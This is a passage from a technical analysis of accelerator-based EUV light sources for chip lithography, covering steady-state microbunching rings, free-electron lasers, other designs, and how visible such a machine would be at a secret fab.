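A ring with 10-nanometre bunches would be no better than an ordinary synchrotron, even though its bunches were a million times shorter.

The beam also has to be narrow, because light from electrons on opposite sides of a wide beam is out of phase when seen from an angle. With 3-nanometre bunches and 1 ampere, Deng calculates at least 1.8 kilowatts from a beam 5 micrometres wide and 0.93 kilowatts from one 20 micrometres wide. If the bunches grew to 5 nanometres, the power would fall to roughly 56 and 29 watts.

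### Using a laser to bunch the beam

A radio-frequency cavity makes long bunches because its waves are around a metre long. SSMB instead bunches the electrons with an infrared laser, whose waves are about a micrometre long. *Average and statistical properties of coherent radiation from steady-state microbunching* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that a laser beam can't do this to electrons that travel straight along it, because its electric field points sideways and so can't speed them up or slow them down. An undulator makes the electrons swerve from side to side, so that they move partly along the field. Whether an electron gains or loses energy then depends on where it sits in the laser's wave.

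This only changes the electrons' energies. To move them closer together, the ring relies on the fact that electrons with different energies take slightly different times to complete a lap. In Deng's notation, one pass through the laser and one lap of the ring change an electron as follows:

δ₁ = δ₀ + A sin(2πz₀/λ_L)

z₁ = z₀ − ηC₀δ₁

The first line describes how the laser, with strength A and wavelength λ_L, raises or lowers the energy of an electron at position z₀ along the beam. The electron's energy initially differs from the intended one by a fraction δ₀. The second line describes the electron's lap, where C₀ is the ring's circumference and η (the phase slippage factor) measures how strongly the lap time depends on energy. With suitable values, electrons ahead of a certain point in each laser wave drop back and those behind it catch up, so they collect in microbunches one laser wavelength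 apart.

In a free-electron laser, another accelerator source, microbunches grow as the beam interacts with its own light, but this degrades the beam so much that the microbunches can be used only once. SSMB aims to keep the same microbunches lap after lap. Its success depends on two opposing effects. Electrons emit light as separate packets, or photons, at random moments, and each emission jolts the electron and blurs the bunch. But electrons with too much energy radiate more, and the cavity restores only the average loss, so the electrons' energies gradually move back toward the average. In a steady state, this correction balances the blurring, and the microbunches last as long as the beam does.

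### The Berlin experiments

SSMB has been tested on a real beam only at the Metrology Light Source, a 48-metre ring in Berlin. Chao contacted its operators in 2017, according to Accelerating News' *Experiment reveals new options for synchrotron light sources*. A team from Tsinghua, the research centre Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin and Germany's national metrology institute planned three stages: one laser shot, then about a thousand shots on consecutive laps, then a true steady state.

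A paper in *Nature* in February 2021 described the first stage. A single 1,064-nanometre infrared pulse, about 10 nanoseconds long, passed through a 4-metre undulator together with the electrons. The electrons went once round the ring and radiated in step when they passed through the undulator again. The light occupied a narrow band and its power rose with the square of the number of electrons, as expected from microbunches. The bunching survived for several more laps.

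To get this result, the team had to cut η about 1,500-fold, to 0.00002, so that the natural spread in the electrons' energies would blur their positions by only 170 nanometres a lap. They also had to lower the beam energy from 630 to 250 MeV, because electrons at higher energies emit more energetic photons and so are jolted more. At 630 MeV, the jolts alone would have blurred the bunches by 260 nanometres a lap. At 250 MeV, they blurred them by 26 nanometres, which hardly matters for infrared light but is almost nine times the length of the bunch that Tsinghua wants for EUV.

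Deng attributes this blurring to the ring's few, sharply bending magnets. An electron that loses energy partway through one of these magnets takes a noticeably different path through the rest of the ring. Deng therefore doubts that the Berlin ring can reach a true steady state even in the infrared, and expects the third stage to need a new ring.

*Steady state microbunching high power light source* (Pan, Chao and colleagues, 2025) reported in September 2025 that, in a second round of measurements, the electrons had radiated in step over multiple laps, in close agreement with theory. The laser had still acted on them only once, so the measurements showed how long a pattern lasts after one push, but not that a laser could maintain it.

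The repeated-laser stage was then just beginning. *Preparing the next phase of the steady-state microbunching proof-of-principle experiment* (Kruschinski, 2025) described the preparations that same month. The first results came in May 2026, in *Quasi-Steady-State Microbunching from Multi-Turn Laser Modulation at the Metrology Light Source* (Kruschinski, Grossman and colleagues). The team used a laser that fires 6.25 million times a second, once per lap of the electrons. Its pulses have a thousandth of the peak power of the earlier laser's, so each push is about 30 times weaker. The equipment can't detect the electrons' light while the laser is firing, so the team fired a chosen number of shots, stopped, and measured the light from the next laps.

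One shot produced very little light. The light was strongest after three shots, dipped at about five, and peaked again at about eight. Simulations predict this kind of rise and fall when electrons swing back and forth inside the small traps the laser creates. Kruschinski and colleagues also saw light from electrons emitting in step after as many as 1,000 shots, and they think the electrons may already have settled into a quasi-steady state.

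That interpretation is plausible but not yet established. After many shots, the light stayed stronger than the simulations predict. Shifting the first peak from nine shots to two took a change in η about five times as large as expected. The team suspects that effects missing from the simple simulation explain these differences. It has not yet shown how the result depends on the timing between the laser and the electrons. That dependence would be good evidence that the laser is holding the bunches.

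Even if this experiment succeeded completely, it would be about a thousand times too short to test a true steady state. A thousand laps take 160 microseconds, while the electrons in this ring need about 180 milliseconds, or more than a million laps, to settle by giving off light. The light has a wavelength 79 times that of EUV, and the microbunches are hundreds of times longer than 3 nanometres. The 2021 experiment is even further from a steady-state EUV source, since its laser fired only once. Together the two experiments give good reason to believe the basic mechanism, but they provide little evidence about whether it can work at 13.5 nanometres.

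### How Tsinghua's design has changed

In 2021 Tsinghua was considering a ring about 150 metres around, with electrons of at least 400 MeV and a current of at least 1 ampere. *Progress of Tsinghua SSMB EUV Light Source Development* (Deng, 2021) gave the goal as more than a kilowatt for each scanner, with several scanners on one ring. *Update of Tsinghua SSMB EUV Light Source Development* (Deng, 2022) suggested that the circumference might shrink to 100 metres. Later designs have grown, mainly because the team repeatedly found its methods for making nanometre bunches inadequate.

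In the simplest method, which the team calls weak focusing, a laser gently holds the bunches together all the way round the ring, as in Berlin. Reducing η shortens the bunches, but the practical lower limit on η leaves them 50 to 100 nanometres long. In *Useful Formulas and Example Parameters Set*, Deng, Chao and colleagues therefore recommend this method only for light with wavelengths above about 100 nanometres.

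Strong focusing instead squeezes each bunch sharply just before it reaches the undulator that makes the EUV light. It can produce bunches a few nanometres long, but it needs around a gigawatt of laser power, which no laser supplies continuously. The usual way to get high power is an optical enhancement cavity, in which light from a modest laser builds up between highly reflective mirrors. The best of these cavities hold about a megawatt. The laser could reach a gigawatt in short bursts, but then the ring would produce EUV light only in short bursts, and the average power would be low.

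Deng, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Micro-Bunching based on Transverse-Longitudinal Coupling*, tried to get round this by using the beam's shape. A beam in a flat ring is naturally very thin vertically. Suitable magnets can exchange some of that thinness for thinness along the direction of travel, which reduces the demands on the laser. Their example is a 200-metre ring at 600 MeV that produces 1 kilowatt. It includes 40 metres of damping wigglers, strong magnets used only to make the electrons radiate more and so settle faster. Deng and colleagues called this the most promising approach at the time.

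By September 2025, Pan and colleagues were describing a "complete design" for a kilowatt ring and a simulation of it from start to end. In May 2026, Zhao, Pan and colleagues presented a 350-watt ring in *The lattice design for very high average power steady-state microbunching* and said that all its parameters were consistent with one another for the first time. If so, the earlier kilowatt designs each had at least one value that did not fit the rest, and calling one of them complete was probably optimistic. Zhao and Pan did not plan to publish a full paper on the 350-watt ring, so outsiders can't check it in detail.

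Two months later the team returned to a kilowatt with a new method. Deng, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source*, no longer try to squeeze whole bunches to a few nanometres. They create a fine pattern inside a longer bunch and erase it again on every lap:

1. A first laser keeps the electrons in microbunches about 250 nanometres long, which is well within the reach of weak focusing.
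2. A set of magnets stretches each microbunch to about 5 micrometres. This sorts the electrons by energy, so that those at any one point have almost the same energy.
3. A second laser adds a slight ripple to their energies. Because the electrons are already sorted, a weak ripple is enough.
4. A shorter set of magnets turns the ripple into sharp peaks of density, which repeat strongly at one 76th of the laser's wavelength, or about 13.5 nanometres.
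5. The electrons pass through an undulator just under 2 metres long and give off EUV light.
6. A third laser and two more sets of magnets reverse steps 2 to 4, and the microbunches return to their original length.

The bunching factor at the nth fraction of the laser wavelength is then at most

b ≈ 0.67/(n + 1)^(1/3) × exp(−(2πσ/λ_L)²/2)

This resembles the earlier formula, but the exponential contains the laser's wavelength instead of the EUV wavelength. With n = 76 and a 1,030-nanometre laser, a 248-nanometre bunch has a b of 0.05, whereas it would otherwise give no EUV light in step. Adding some laser light at a third of the laser's wavelength raises b to about 0.095. According to Deng and colleagues, the sorting step lowers the laser power needed from a gigawatt to a megawatt.

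The table compares the three kilowatt designs. In the first column, the share of the ring filled by the beam comes from the 2023 paper on SSMB light, which mentions a beam filling more than half the ring.

| | 2021–23 | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron energy | 400 MeV | 600 MeV | 600 MeV |
| Average current | 1 A | 0.2 A | 0.5 A |
| Share of the ring filled with electrons | over 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
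| Peak current | under 2 A | 40 A | 50 A |
| Bunching factor at 13.5 nm | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.095 |

Tsinghua has in effect accepted poorer bunching and made up for it by crowding the electrons into a small part of the ring. Average EUV power is proportional to the square of the average current, divided by the share of the ring that is filled. An average current of half an ampere packed into 1 per cent of the ring therefore produces as much EUV power as 5 amperes spread all the way round, but the crowded electrons disturb one another more.

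### What could still stop it working

The July 2026 design depends on erasing the pattern almost perfectly, because any leftover error makes the bunch slightly worse and each lap adds more. Deng and colleagues assume that electrons stray from their proper positions by only 0.14 nanometres, about the width of an atom, as they cross many metres of magnets and undulators between the second laser and the third. They say that achieving this will take dedicated work on the magnets and on the scattering of electrons off one another.

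If the real error were larger, the ring would need more damping to compensate. The design already has 52 metres of wigglers, in which the beam gives off 97 kilowatts to produce 1 kilowatt of EUV. In the team's formula, the energy each electron must lose per lap rises with the square of the error. At 0.28 nanometres, the ring would need about four times as much damping, or over 200 metres of the same wigglers, which is longer than the whole 2024 ring.

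The laser power needed is closer to what has been achieved. The second and third lasers each need about 1 megawatt stored between mirrors, and the paper cites a record of 710 kilowatts held steadily in a two-mirror cavity. But Deng and colleagues drew their cavity with four mirrors in 2023, because light bouncing straight back between two mirrors would hit the electrons head-on. The new design also needs all three lasers to stay synchronized with the electrons to within a small fraction of a wavelength for as long as the ring runs. The Berlin team has yet to demonstrate this kind of synchronization with one laser, and the Tsinghua team lists it as a critical issue that is still being worked on.

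The remaining difficulties arise because electrons in a dense bunch collide and gradually spread out. In the 2024 design, the wigglers damped the beam's vertical motion in 2.4 milliseconds, about three times as fast as collisions disturbed it, which was a fairly comfortable margin. But by 2026 the same team called controlling these collisions "challenging" for that design.

A dense bunch can also break up under the force of its own light. Deng and colleagues calculated in 2024 that this would begin at a peak current of 79 amperes, well above the 40 they planned to use. They attributed the high threshold largely to how much lap times in that ring varied with energy. The July 2026 ring needs lap times that hardly vary, and the relevant quantity (η times the circumference) is 10,000 times smaller. The peak current has also risen to 50 amperes. The 2024 threshold therefore does not apply to the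 new ring, and the new paper gives no equivalent. It reports only that preliminary studies are encouraging and that more are needed.

*Stochastic Cooling Enhanced Steady-State Microbunching* (2025) combines steady-state microbunching with a technique that uses a beam's own signal to correct its electrons, and *Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source* (2025) describes a different magnet layout for strong EUV light. The field is young, and nobody has settled on a design firm enough to order parts for.

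### Getting the light to a scanner

Nearly all the light from an SSMB ring would fall within the wavelength range that EUV mirrors reflect. Deng (2024), in *Low Longitudinal Emittance and Steady-State Micro-Bunching Storage Rings*, expects the light to occupy a band about 1 per cent wide and to spread by only about 0.1 milliradians, or a millimetre for every 10 metres. The ring would also produce no tin debris to coat the mirrors. The light's brightness should be steady too. Deng calculates that the output varies by about 2 per cent from one microbunch to the next, but in that design a microbunch passes every few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so the variation would average out long before an exposure ended.

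The beam is so narrow that, ten metres from the undulator, 1 kilowatt would land on about 3 square millimetres, or some 300 watts per square millimetre. A mirror at a glancing angle of one degree to the beam would spread this power over an area 57 times as large, which cooling could probably handle. The light is also coherent, like a laser's, so it tends to form a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots. A scanner needs even illumination, so it would need added optics to widen and scramble the beam. ASML's scanners take in a broad cone of light from a plasma, so a scanner built for a ring would need a different front end.

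Every extra mirror loses light. If the path to the scanner had four glancing mirrors that each reflect 90 per cent and one ordinary EUV mirror that reflects 70 per cent, about 46 per cent of the light would arrive. A 1-kilowatt ring would then deliver about 460 watts, somewhat less than ASML's source supplies.

That would be more than enough for the small reference fab, which needs 35 to 40 exposures an hour. If ASML's 600 watts support 220 exposures an hour, roughly 100 watts should be enough. Even the 350-watt ring of May 2026 would deliver about 160 watts after the same losses. The large fab, with 960 exposures an hour, would need around 2,600 watts at its scanners, and so close to 6 kilowatts from the ring. Deng and colleagues say one ring could in principle hold several EUV undulators, but their calculations cover only one.

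### Whether anyone is building one

There is no public evidence that any government or company had funded or begun building a dedicated SSMB ring by December 2026. After the first Berlin result, Chuanxiang Tang, who leads the work at Tsinghua University, said in an account published by the university that he hoped to build a ring in Beijing in the next five to six years if it was funded. In both 2021 and 2022, the team said in presentations that it was still looking for funds. In 2023, Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Researchers Develop Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Technology... Promoting Localization Amid US Sanctions* relayed a report of a planned lithography plant in Xiong'an, south of Beijing, but the team's later papers mention no such project.

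In September 2025 Pan and colleagues still called the kilowatt ring a proposal and said research on its key technologies was under way. The July 2026 paper lists ordinary research grants from China's natural science foundation, a national research programme, a Beijing scheme for young scientists and Tsinghua. Such grants pay for studies and laboratory equipment, but building a ring with 50 metres of superconducting wigglers would need a much larger budget.

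A lack of public evidence would be only weak evidence that no SSMB ring is being built, since China also built its EUV prototype in Shenzhen secretly. The technical papers are stronger evidence, because they show that in July 2026 the leading experts on SSMB were still changing its basic method and listing unsolved problems in its physics. A government would have little reason to start building a ring whose magnets nobody can yet specify, unless it had a better design that these experts didn't know about or weren't allowed to publish.

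If Tang's estimate of five to six years still holds, a ring funded in 2027 would be ready in 2032 or 2033, and engineers would then have to connect it to a scanner. For now, a foreign agency can follow much of the work through conference papers. It would have reason to look more closely if the Tsinghua authors stopped publishing, or if an unexplained buyer began ordering superconducting wigglers and megawatt-class laser cavities.

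## Free-electron lasers and other accelerator sources for EUV

A storage ring uses the same electrons for hours, so making them emit EUV light must barely disturb them. A free-electron laser avoids this constraint by sending each bunch of electrons through its magnets only once. Research lasers such as FLASH in Hamburg already produce EUV light, but with far too little average power for a fab. The Japanese accelerator laboratory KEK and the American start-up xLight have designed versions that could supply ten or more scanners. Shanghai has a large linear accelerator under construction, and research groups there are also designing rings that would compete with SSMB.

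### How a linear accelerator drives a laser

A linear accelerator, or linac, is a straight row of radio-frequency cavities like those in a storage ring. Bunches of electrons enter at one end and gain energy in each cavity. Magnets then compress the bunches lengthwise and send them into an undulator tens of metres long.

At first the electrons sit at random positions and give off weak light. The light travels slightly faster than they do and gains one wavelength on them in every undulator period, so it keeps pushing each electron the same way. Some electrons speed up, others slow down, and they gather into slices one wavelength apart. The slices radiate in step, the stronger light sharpens the slices, and the power grows exponentially:

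P(z) ≈ (P₀/9) × e^(z/L_G), where L_G = λᵤ/(4π√3ρ)

Here z is the distance along the undulator, P₀ is the power of the initial random light, and L_G is the distance over which the power grows about 2.7 times. The number ρ, called the Pierce parameter, is larger for denser beams. Growth stops when the electrons have lost so much energy that they no longer match the light's wavelength. By then they have given up a fraction of roughly ρ, which leads to a useful rule:

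average light power ≈ ρ × average beam power

For EUV, ρ is typically one or two thousandths. A kilowatt of light therefore requires an electron beam of at least half a megawatt, and the electrons leave the undulator with more than 99 per cent of their energy.

A low-power free-electron laser can be fairly small. Dattoli, Doria and colleagues (2001), in *Extreme Ultraviolet (EUV) Sources for Lithography based on Synchrotron Radiation*, proposed a 500 MeV linac in a fab's basement, with vacuum pipes carrying 50 watts of EUV up through the cleanroom floor. The undulator would be 11 metres long. They estimated that the linac would be about 30 metres long with superconducting cavities and under 15 metres with copper ones.

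The copper version looks unrealistic. It would need an average current of 30 microamperes, but copper linacs for free-electron lasers can carry only about 0.1 microamperes before heat deforms the cavities, according to *High-power EUV free-electron laser for future lithography* (Nakamura, 2023). Superconducting linacs typically carry a few tens of microamperes. In *Potential of the FLASH FEL technology* (2011), Schneidmiller, Vogel and colleagues calculated that a superconducting machine like the one in Hamburg could produce up to 2.6 kilowatts.

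### Reusing the beam's energy

KEK wants more than 10 kilowatts of EUV, enough to give ten scanners a kilowatt each. Its design uses 800 MeV electrons at about 10 milliamperes, which gives a beam power of 8 megawatts. An ordinary linac would send nearly all of that power into a beam dump, a heavily shielded block that stops the electrons and becomes radioactive.

An energy-recovery linac recovers most of the electron beam's energy. After the undulator, magnets steer the electrons back to the linac's entrance. They arrive when its fields point the opposite way, so the cavities slow them down, and the energy they give up accelerates the next bunches. In KEK's design, the electrons drop from 800 MeV to about 11 MeV before reaching the dump. *The Development of Energy-Recovery Linacs* (2022) gives the dumped power as 100 kilowatts, compared with 8 megawatts without energy recovery.

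Nakamura simulated the machine from the electron gun to the undulator and back, and calculated an EUV output of 17.8 kilowatts. Doubling the number of bunches would give 35.5 kilowatts. The simulation leaves out some effects within the beam and errors in the equipment, so a real machine would probably produce less.

Three metres beyond the undulator, each pulse carries about half the energy per unit area needed to damage an EUV mirror. Curved mirrors at glancing angles would spread the light and split it into ten beams, reducing the energy per unit area several thousandfold.

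The linac has 64 cavities, which give the electrons 12.5 MeV per metre and take up 64 metres on their own. The light needs another 50 to 60 metres of undulator to reach full power. *Using a Free-Electron Laser as a Light Source for Extreme Ultraviolet*, a post on an internet forum, describes a racetrack about 200 metres long and 20 metres wide. A forum post is a weak source, but the dimensions are consistent with the lengths of the parts.

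Nakamura estimates that the whole source would use 7 megawatts and cost $400 million to build. That is 0.7 megawatts per kilowatt of EUV, compared with 4.4 for an ASML source of the 250-watt generation. ASML's current machine makes 600 watts of EUV using about 1.2 megawatts, or 2 megawatts per kilowatt, so KEK's advantage has fallen from about six to one to about three to one.

A state secretly equipping just the small reference fab could build a simpler laser without energy recovery. The fab needs about 100 watts at its scanner, so the laser would have to produce perhaps 200 watts if half the light is lost on the way. In KEK's simulation, the electrons turn 0.23 per cent of their energy into light, so 200 watts would take a beam of less than 90 kilowatts. That is below what KEK's dump has to absorb even with energy recovery. Compared with KEK's design, electricity use would fall much less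 than light output, because refrigeration is the largest single item in KEK's estimate and the cavities need much the same cooling however little light the laser makes.

### Why the accelerator needs a helium plant

Electric currents in a cavity's walls turn some of the energy into heat. Copper cavities limit this heating by running in short pulses with long gaps between them. If KEK's linac used copper and ran continuously at the same field strength, its walls would give off about 3 megawatts per metre, by the usual formula for such cavities, or some 200 megawatts over 64 metres. That is more than the large reference fab uses.

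Niobium cavities give off very little heat because niobium becomes superconducting at about 9 kelvin. They work best at about 2 kelvin, so the operator has to cool them with liquid helium. At that temperature, a perfect refrigerator would use about 150 watts of electricity for each watt of heat it removed, and real ones use several times as much. The refrigeration plant in KEK's design draws 3.2 of the 7 megawatts, but it probably removes no more than about 4 kilowatts of heat.

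A different material could make this plant much smaller. The *European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2022) describes KEK's plans to make cavities from niobium-tin, a compound that stays superconducting at higher temperatures. A compact freezer could cool them instead of a central helium plant, and KEK hopes to offer such accelerators to universities, companies and hospitals.

### What KEK has measured

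KEK has tested parts of the scheme on a small energy-recovery linac. Its 17.5 MeV electrons have too little energy to make EUV, so in early 2021 the team used two 3-metre undulators to produce infrared light at 20 micrometres, about 1,500 times the EUV wavelength. The light grew along the undulators as expected in a free-electron laser, but pulses from the second undulator had much less energy than simulated. Nakamura attributes the shortfall mainly to electrons repelling one another, an effect that matters less at 800 MeV.

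The test ran the beam in one-microsecond bursts, five times a second, so the beam was on for five millionths of the time. The electrons went straight to a dump, so the linac recovered none of their energy. A year later the team recovered almost all the energy from a continuous beam of 250 microamperes, but with smaller bunches and no laser light. This linac had carried at most about 1 milliampere, a tenth of what the EUV machine needs.

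An earlier infrared laser at the Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia produced more than 10 kilowatts of light while using energy recovery. It built up the light between two mirrors, but Nakamura notes that mirrors reflect too poorly for this at wavelengths below about 100 nanometres. So there is good evidence that energy recovery works at high power, but only indirect evidence that it works with a single-pass EUV laser. In 2024, Nakamura, Kato and colleagues still listed a reliable 10-milliampere electron gun, more efficient cavities and a cheaper undulator as work to finish before building a prototype.

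### xLight and the commercial case

In 2013, when ASML's plasma source was late and weak, several groups, including ASML, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and KEK, began studying accelerators as EUV sources. Hosler (2024), in *Brighter, Sustainable Light Sources for Moore's Law*, recounts that fabs were reluctant to make all their scanners depend on one machine. A fab making 100,000 3-nanometre wafers a month can earn up to $3 million an hour, and a fault in the accelerator would stop every layer that uses EUV. The usual proposal was to build two accelerators in separate vaults, so that one could run while engineers repaired the other. A secret programme could avoid the expense of a second accelerator by tolerating stoppages.

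xLight has revived the idea with government money. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a final award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York. The company aims to use it in 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. Nguyen (2026), in *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography*, describes xLight's approach as a superconducting energy-recovery linac that feeds several scanners at once, and supports it with simulations and conceptual analysis.

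xLight has not made its machine's specifications clear. Its web page *Utility-Scale Light For The Whole Fab* promises four times more light for up to 12 scanners, but also gives the number of scanners as 16. If the comparison is with ASML's 600 watts, 12 scanners would need about 29 kilowatts of light in total, close to the output of KEK's machine with twice the bunches. Kelez's undated slides, *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, show an underground vault outside the fab and a schedule running to 2030. Neither the website nor the slides give a beam energy, a length or an electricity demand.

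Interest from a large customer could speed this up. TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Elon Musk expressed support for free-electron lasers in connection with Terafab, a planned chip plant. ASML is staying with plasma sources and aiming for 1,000 watts, according to Shilov's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (2026).

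It is uncertain how quickly a determined buyer could build such a machine. Hosler points out that research accelerators usually take 10 to 20 years to plan and build, but that the Jefferson Laboratory's first infrared laser went from an empty site to producing light in three years. That laser had a single purpose, as a laser for a secret fab would.

### Shorter wavelengths at SHINE

China's closest equivalent is SHINE, a superconducting linac under construction in Shanghai. The facility is about 3 kilometres long, mainly because researchers want X-rays, which require electrons of up to 8,000 MeV. *High-power beyond extreme ultraviolet FEL radiation with flexible polarization at SHINE* (Yang, Gao et al., 2026) examined whether it could also produce light at wavelengths between 6 and 7 nanometres. By the resolution formula, halving the wavelength halves the size of the smallest feature a scanner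 can print, if the optics are equally good.

The design uses 4,500 MeV electrons and a million bunches a second, giving a beam power of 450 kilowatts. With a ρ of 0.0021, the rule above predicts about 950 watts of light, but detailed simulations gave 620 to 790 watts. Gradually weakening the undulator's magnets, which keeps the slowing electrons matched to the light for longer, raised this to between 1.3 and 1.6 kilowatts. The pulse energy varied by less than 5 per cent from shot to shot.

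These results depend on a bunch rate that nobody has yet reached with this kind of machine. Yang and colleagues note that a similar linac at the SLAC laboratory in California has reached 100,000 bunches a second. At that rate, SHINE would produce about 130 to 160 watts. A fab would also need new mirrors, masks and resist for the shorter wavelength.

SHINE is relevant here mainly because its engineers will learn to run superconducting cavities, helium plants and long undulators in an openly declared laboratory. A 13.5-nanometre source would need much less beam energy than SHINE.

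### Making microbunches in a side loop

Another Shanghai group wants to keep the storage ring but avoid the hardest part of SSMB. Its scheme, angular-dispersion-induced microbunching, stores ordinary long bunches in the ring. Microbunches exist only briefly in a bypass, a separate beamline that leaves the ring and rejoins it.

1. A fast magnet, called a kicker, sends the electrons into the bypass.
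2. A vertical bend gives electrons with different energies slightly different upward angles.
3. A laser adds a ripple to their energies as they pass through a short undulator.
4. Two further bends turn the ripple into sharp peaks of density, which repeat at a small fraction of the laser's wavelength.
5. The electrons emit EUV light in step in another undulator.
6. A second laser interaction removes most of the ripple, and the electrons return to the ring to settle.

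The scheme takes advantage of how little a ring's beam spreads vertically. Its bunching factor at the nth fraction of the laser wavelength is

b = Jₙ(nkξA) × exp(−(nkησ)²/2)

where Jₙ is a standard mathematical function (a Bessel function), k is 2π divided by the laser wavelength, A is the size of the energy ripple, and ξ and η describe the bends. The exponential contains σ, the spread in the electrons' vertical angles, where simpler methods have the much more troublesome spread in their energies.

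*A synchrotron-based kilowatt-level radiation source for EUV lithography* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) simulates a 158-metre ring with a 257-nanometre laser and finds a bunching factor, b, of about 0.09 at the 19th harmonic, 13.5 nanometres. By the formula, this requires the electrons to travel parallel to within about half a millimetre per kilometre.

Jiang and colleagues' ring stores a 3-ampere electron beam at 1,000 MeV. Each bunch takes the bypass once every 95 laps, and superconducting wigglers help it settle between passes. Two EUV undulators produce 2.5 kilowatts. Replacing the energy the electrons lose, mostly in the wigglers, takes 2.1 megawatts of radio-frequency power, so the ring's total electricity use would be higher.

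The November 2025 version, *Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues, is more conservative. It uses 1,400 MeV electrons, a 173-metre ring and a current of 1 ampere. The bypass has two EUV undulators, but Lu and colleagues calculate the power from only one. They get 227 watts, or 201 when the simulation includes electrons scattering off one another in the bypass. Each undulator in the 2021 design made about 1.3 kilowatts. Power is lower partly because the bunches are about a third as long and hold about a third as many electrons.

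About 200 watts may be enough for a secret fab. If 46 per cent of that power reached the scanner, as in the light path assumed for an SSMB ring, it would support about 34 exposures an hour, just under the small reference fab's 35 to 40.

Nobody has tested the complete system. Its kicker would have to send each bunch out nearly 33,000 times a second, which Lu and colleagues call a significant challenge, and they have not yet calculated how the EUV light disturbs the electrons that emit it. The ring would also need a separate 1,400 MeV linac to replace lost electrons, so the site would be larger than the ring's circumference suggests. A Shanghai municipal programme for major science projects supports the work, which Lu and colleagues describe as moving toward technical design.

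### Feeding a free-electron laser from a ring

A storage ring could also send its electrons through a long undulator and let microbunches grow without an external laser. But stored electrons differ in energy by around 0.1 per cent, which is close to the Pierce parameter ρ, so many of them fail to stay matched to the light. Lu and colleagues therefore expect such a laser to need a long, expensive undulator.

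*Demonstration of a ring-FEL as an EUV lithography tool*, a 2020 South Korean paper by Jaeyu Lee and colleagues, demonstrated the idea only in simulation. Six years later, Yang and colleagues still describe ring-fed lasers as a proposal. In 2025 a Shanghai group proposed a kilowatt-level version that uses an undulator with a stronger field on one side. Magnets sort the electrons sideways by energy, so each meets the field strength that makes it radiate at the right wavelength. Mirrors feed some of the light back to the start of the undulator, so the light does not have to build up from nothing each time.

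### Acceleration in plasma

Plasma acceleration could replace tens of metres of cavities with a few millimetres of gas. An intense laser pulse tears electrons from the gas atoms and pushes them aside, leaving a wave of electric charge behind it. The electric field in this wave is around 100 billion volts per metre, about 8,000 times that in KEK's cavities, so electrons travelling with the wave could in principle reach 800 MeV in a centimetre. But the undulator would still be at least several metres long, and the laser would fill a large room.

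In 2021 a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics used electrons of about 490 MeV from such an accelerator to produce laser light at 27 nanometres, which is extreme ultraviolet but twice the wavelength that scanners use. The best pulses carried about 150 billionths of a joule, and the driving laser could fire only a few times a second, so the average power was below a millionth of a watt. The small fab's 100 watts is more than 100 million times as much.

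Even if each pulse carried as much EUV as one of KEK's, the laser would have to fire about a million times a second to close this gap. At roughly 5 joules a shot, it would emit about 5 megawatts of light and draw far more than that in electricity, because lasers of this type turn only a small part of their electricity into light. A hidden fab is unlikely to use plasma acceleration without a very different kind of laser.

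### The designs compared

The table includes Tsinghua's 2024 SSMB ring for comparison. "In beam" means power delivered to the electrons, so the site's total electricity use would be higher.

| Scheme | Length or circumference | Beam energy | EUV power | Electricity | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-way laser, Dattoli and colleagues | about 40 m | 500 MeV | 50 W | not given | calculated |
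| Energy-recovery laser, KEK | about 200 m (forum post) | 800 MeV | over 10 kW | 7 MW | simulated; parts tested in infrared |
| Energy-recovery laser, xLight | not given | not given | total not given; 12 or 16 scanners | not given | prototype funded, use planned for 2028 |
| SHINE, at 6–7 nm | about 3 km, whole facility | 4,500 MeV | 0.6–1.6 kW | 0.45 MW in beam | simulated; facility under construction |
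| Angular dispersion, 2021 | 158 m | 1,000 MeV | 2.5 kW | 2.1 MW in beam | simulated |
| Angular dispersion, 2025 | 173 m, plus linac | 1,400 MeV | 0.2 kW from one of two undulators | 1.1 MW in beam | simulated |
| Ring-fed laser | ring plus long undulator | varies | about 1 kW proposed | not given | simulated |
| SSMB, 2024 | 200 m | 600 MeV | 1 kW | not given | calculated; mechanism tested in infrared |
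| Plasma acceleration, at 27 nm | millimetres of gas, plus laser and undulator | about 490 MeV | under 0.000001 W | not given | measured |

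## What an accelerator would add to a fab's visible signs

An accelerator would add a hall, thick concrete, an electricity load and unusual purchases to a fab. Two comparable storage rings have run for years and provide good evidence of how much of this an outsider could see. One is the Metrology Light Source in Berlin, where the SSMB experiments took place. The other is Helios, a compact ring that IBM installed at its chip plant in East Fishkill, New York, in 1991 to test lithography with X-rays.

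### The size of the building

A circular ring 150 metres in circumference is 48 metres across, and it would need other equipment alongside it. In 2022 Li described a planned Tsinghua research facility with a main ring 138 metres in circumference, a linac to supply its electrons and a second ring to spread them into a continuous beam. With eight or nine metres added on every side for shielding, access and some of this equipment, the hall would be about 65 metres square, or 4,200 square metres. That is between a quarter and a half of the small reference fab's footprint, but about 4 or 5 per cent of the large one's.

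The Berlin ring takes up more room for its size. Ott's *The Shielding Design of the Metrology Light Source* includes a plan that covers 40 by 34 metres, although the ring is only 48 metres in circumference. Much of that space is for the scientists who use the light. Big research rings often sit in round buildings because dozens of beams leave them in all directions. A ring that fed a few scanners would emit light from one or two straight sections, so it could sit in a rectangular hall that looked like a warehouse.

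A linear design covers a similar area in a longer, narrower shape. The racetrack for KEK's energy-recovery laser would measure about 200 metres by 20, or about 4,000 square metres before shielding. Buildings that long are common on industrial estates, and the large fab would be longer still, but at the small fab the accelerator building might be the largest on the site. The builders could put the accelerator underground, but the 200-metre trench would then be visible to satellites for months.

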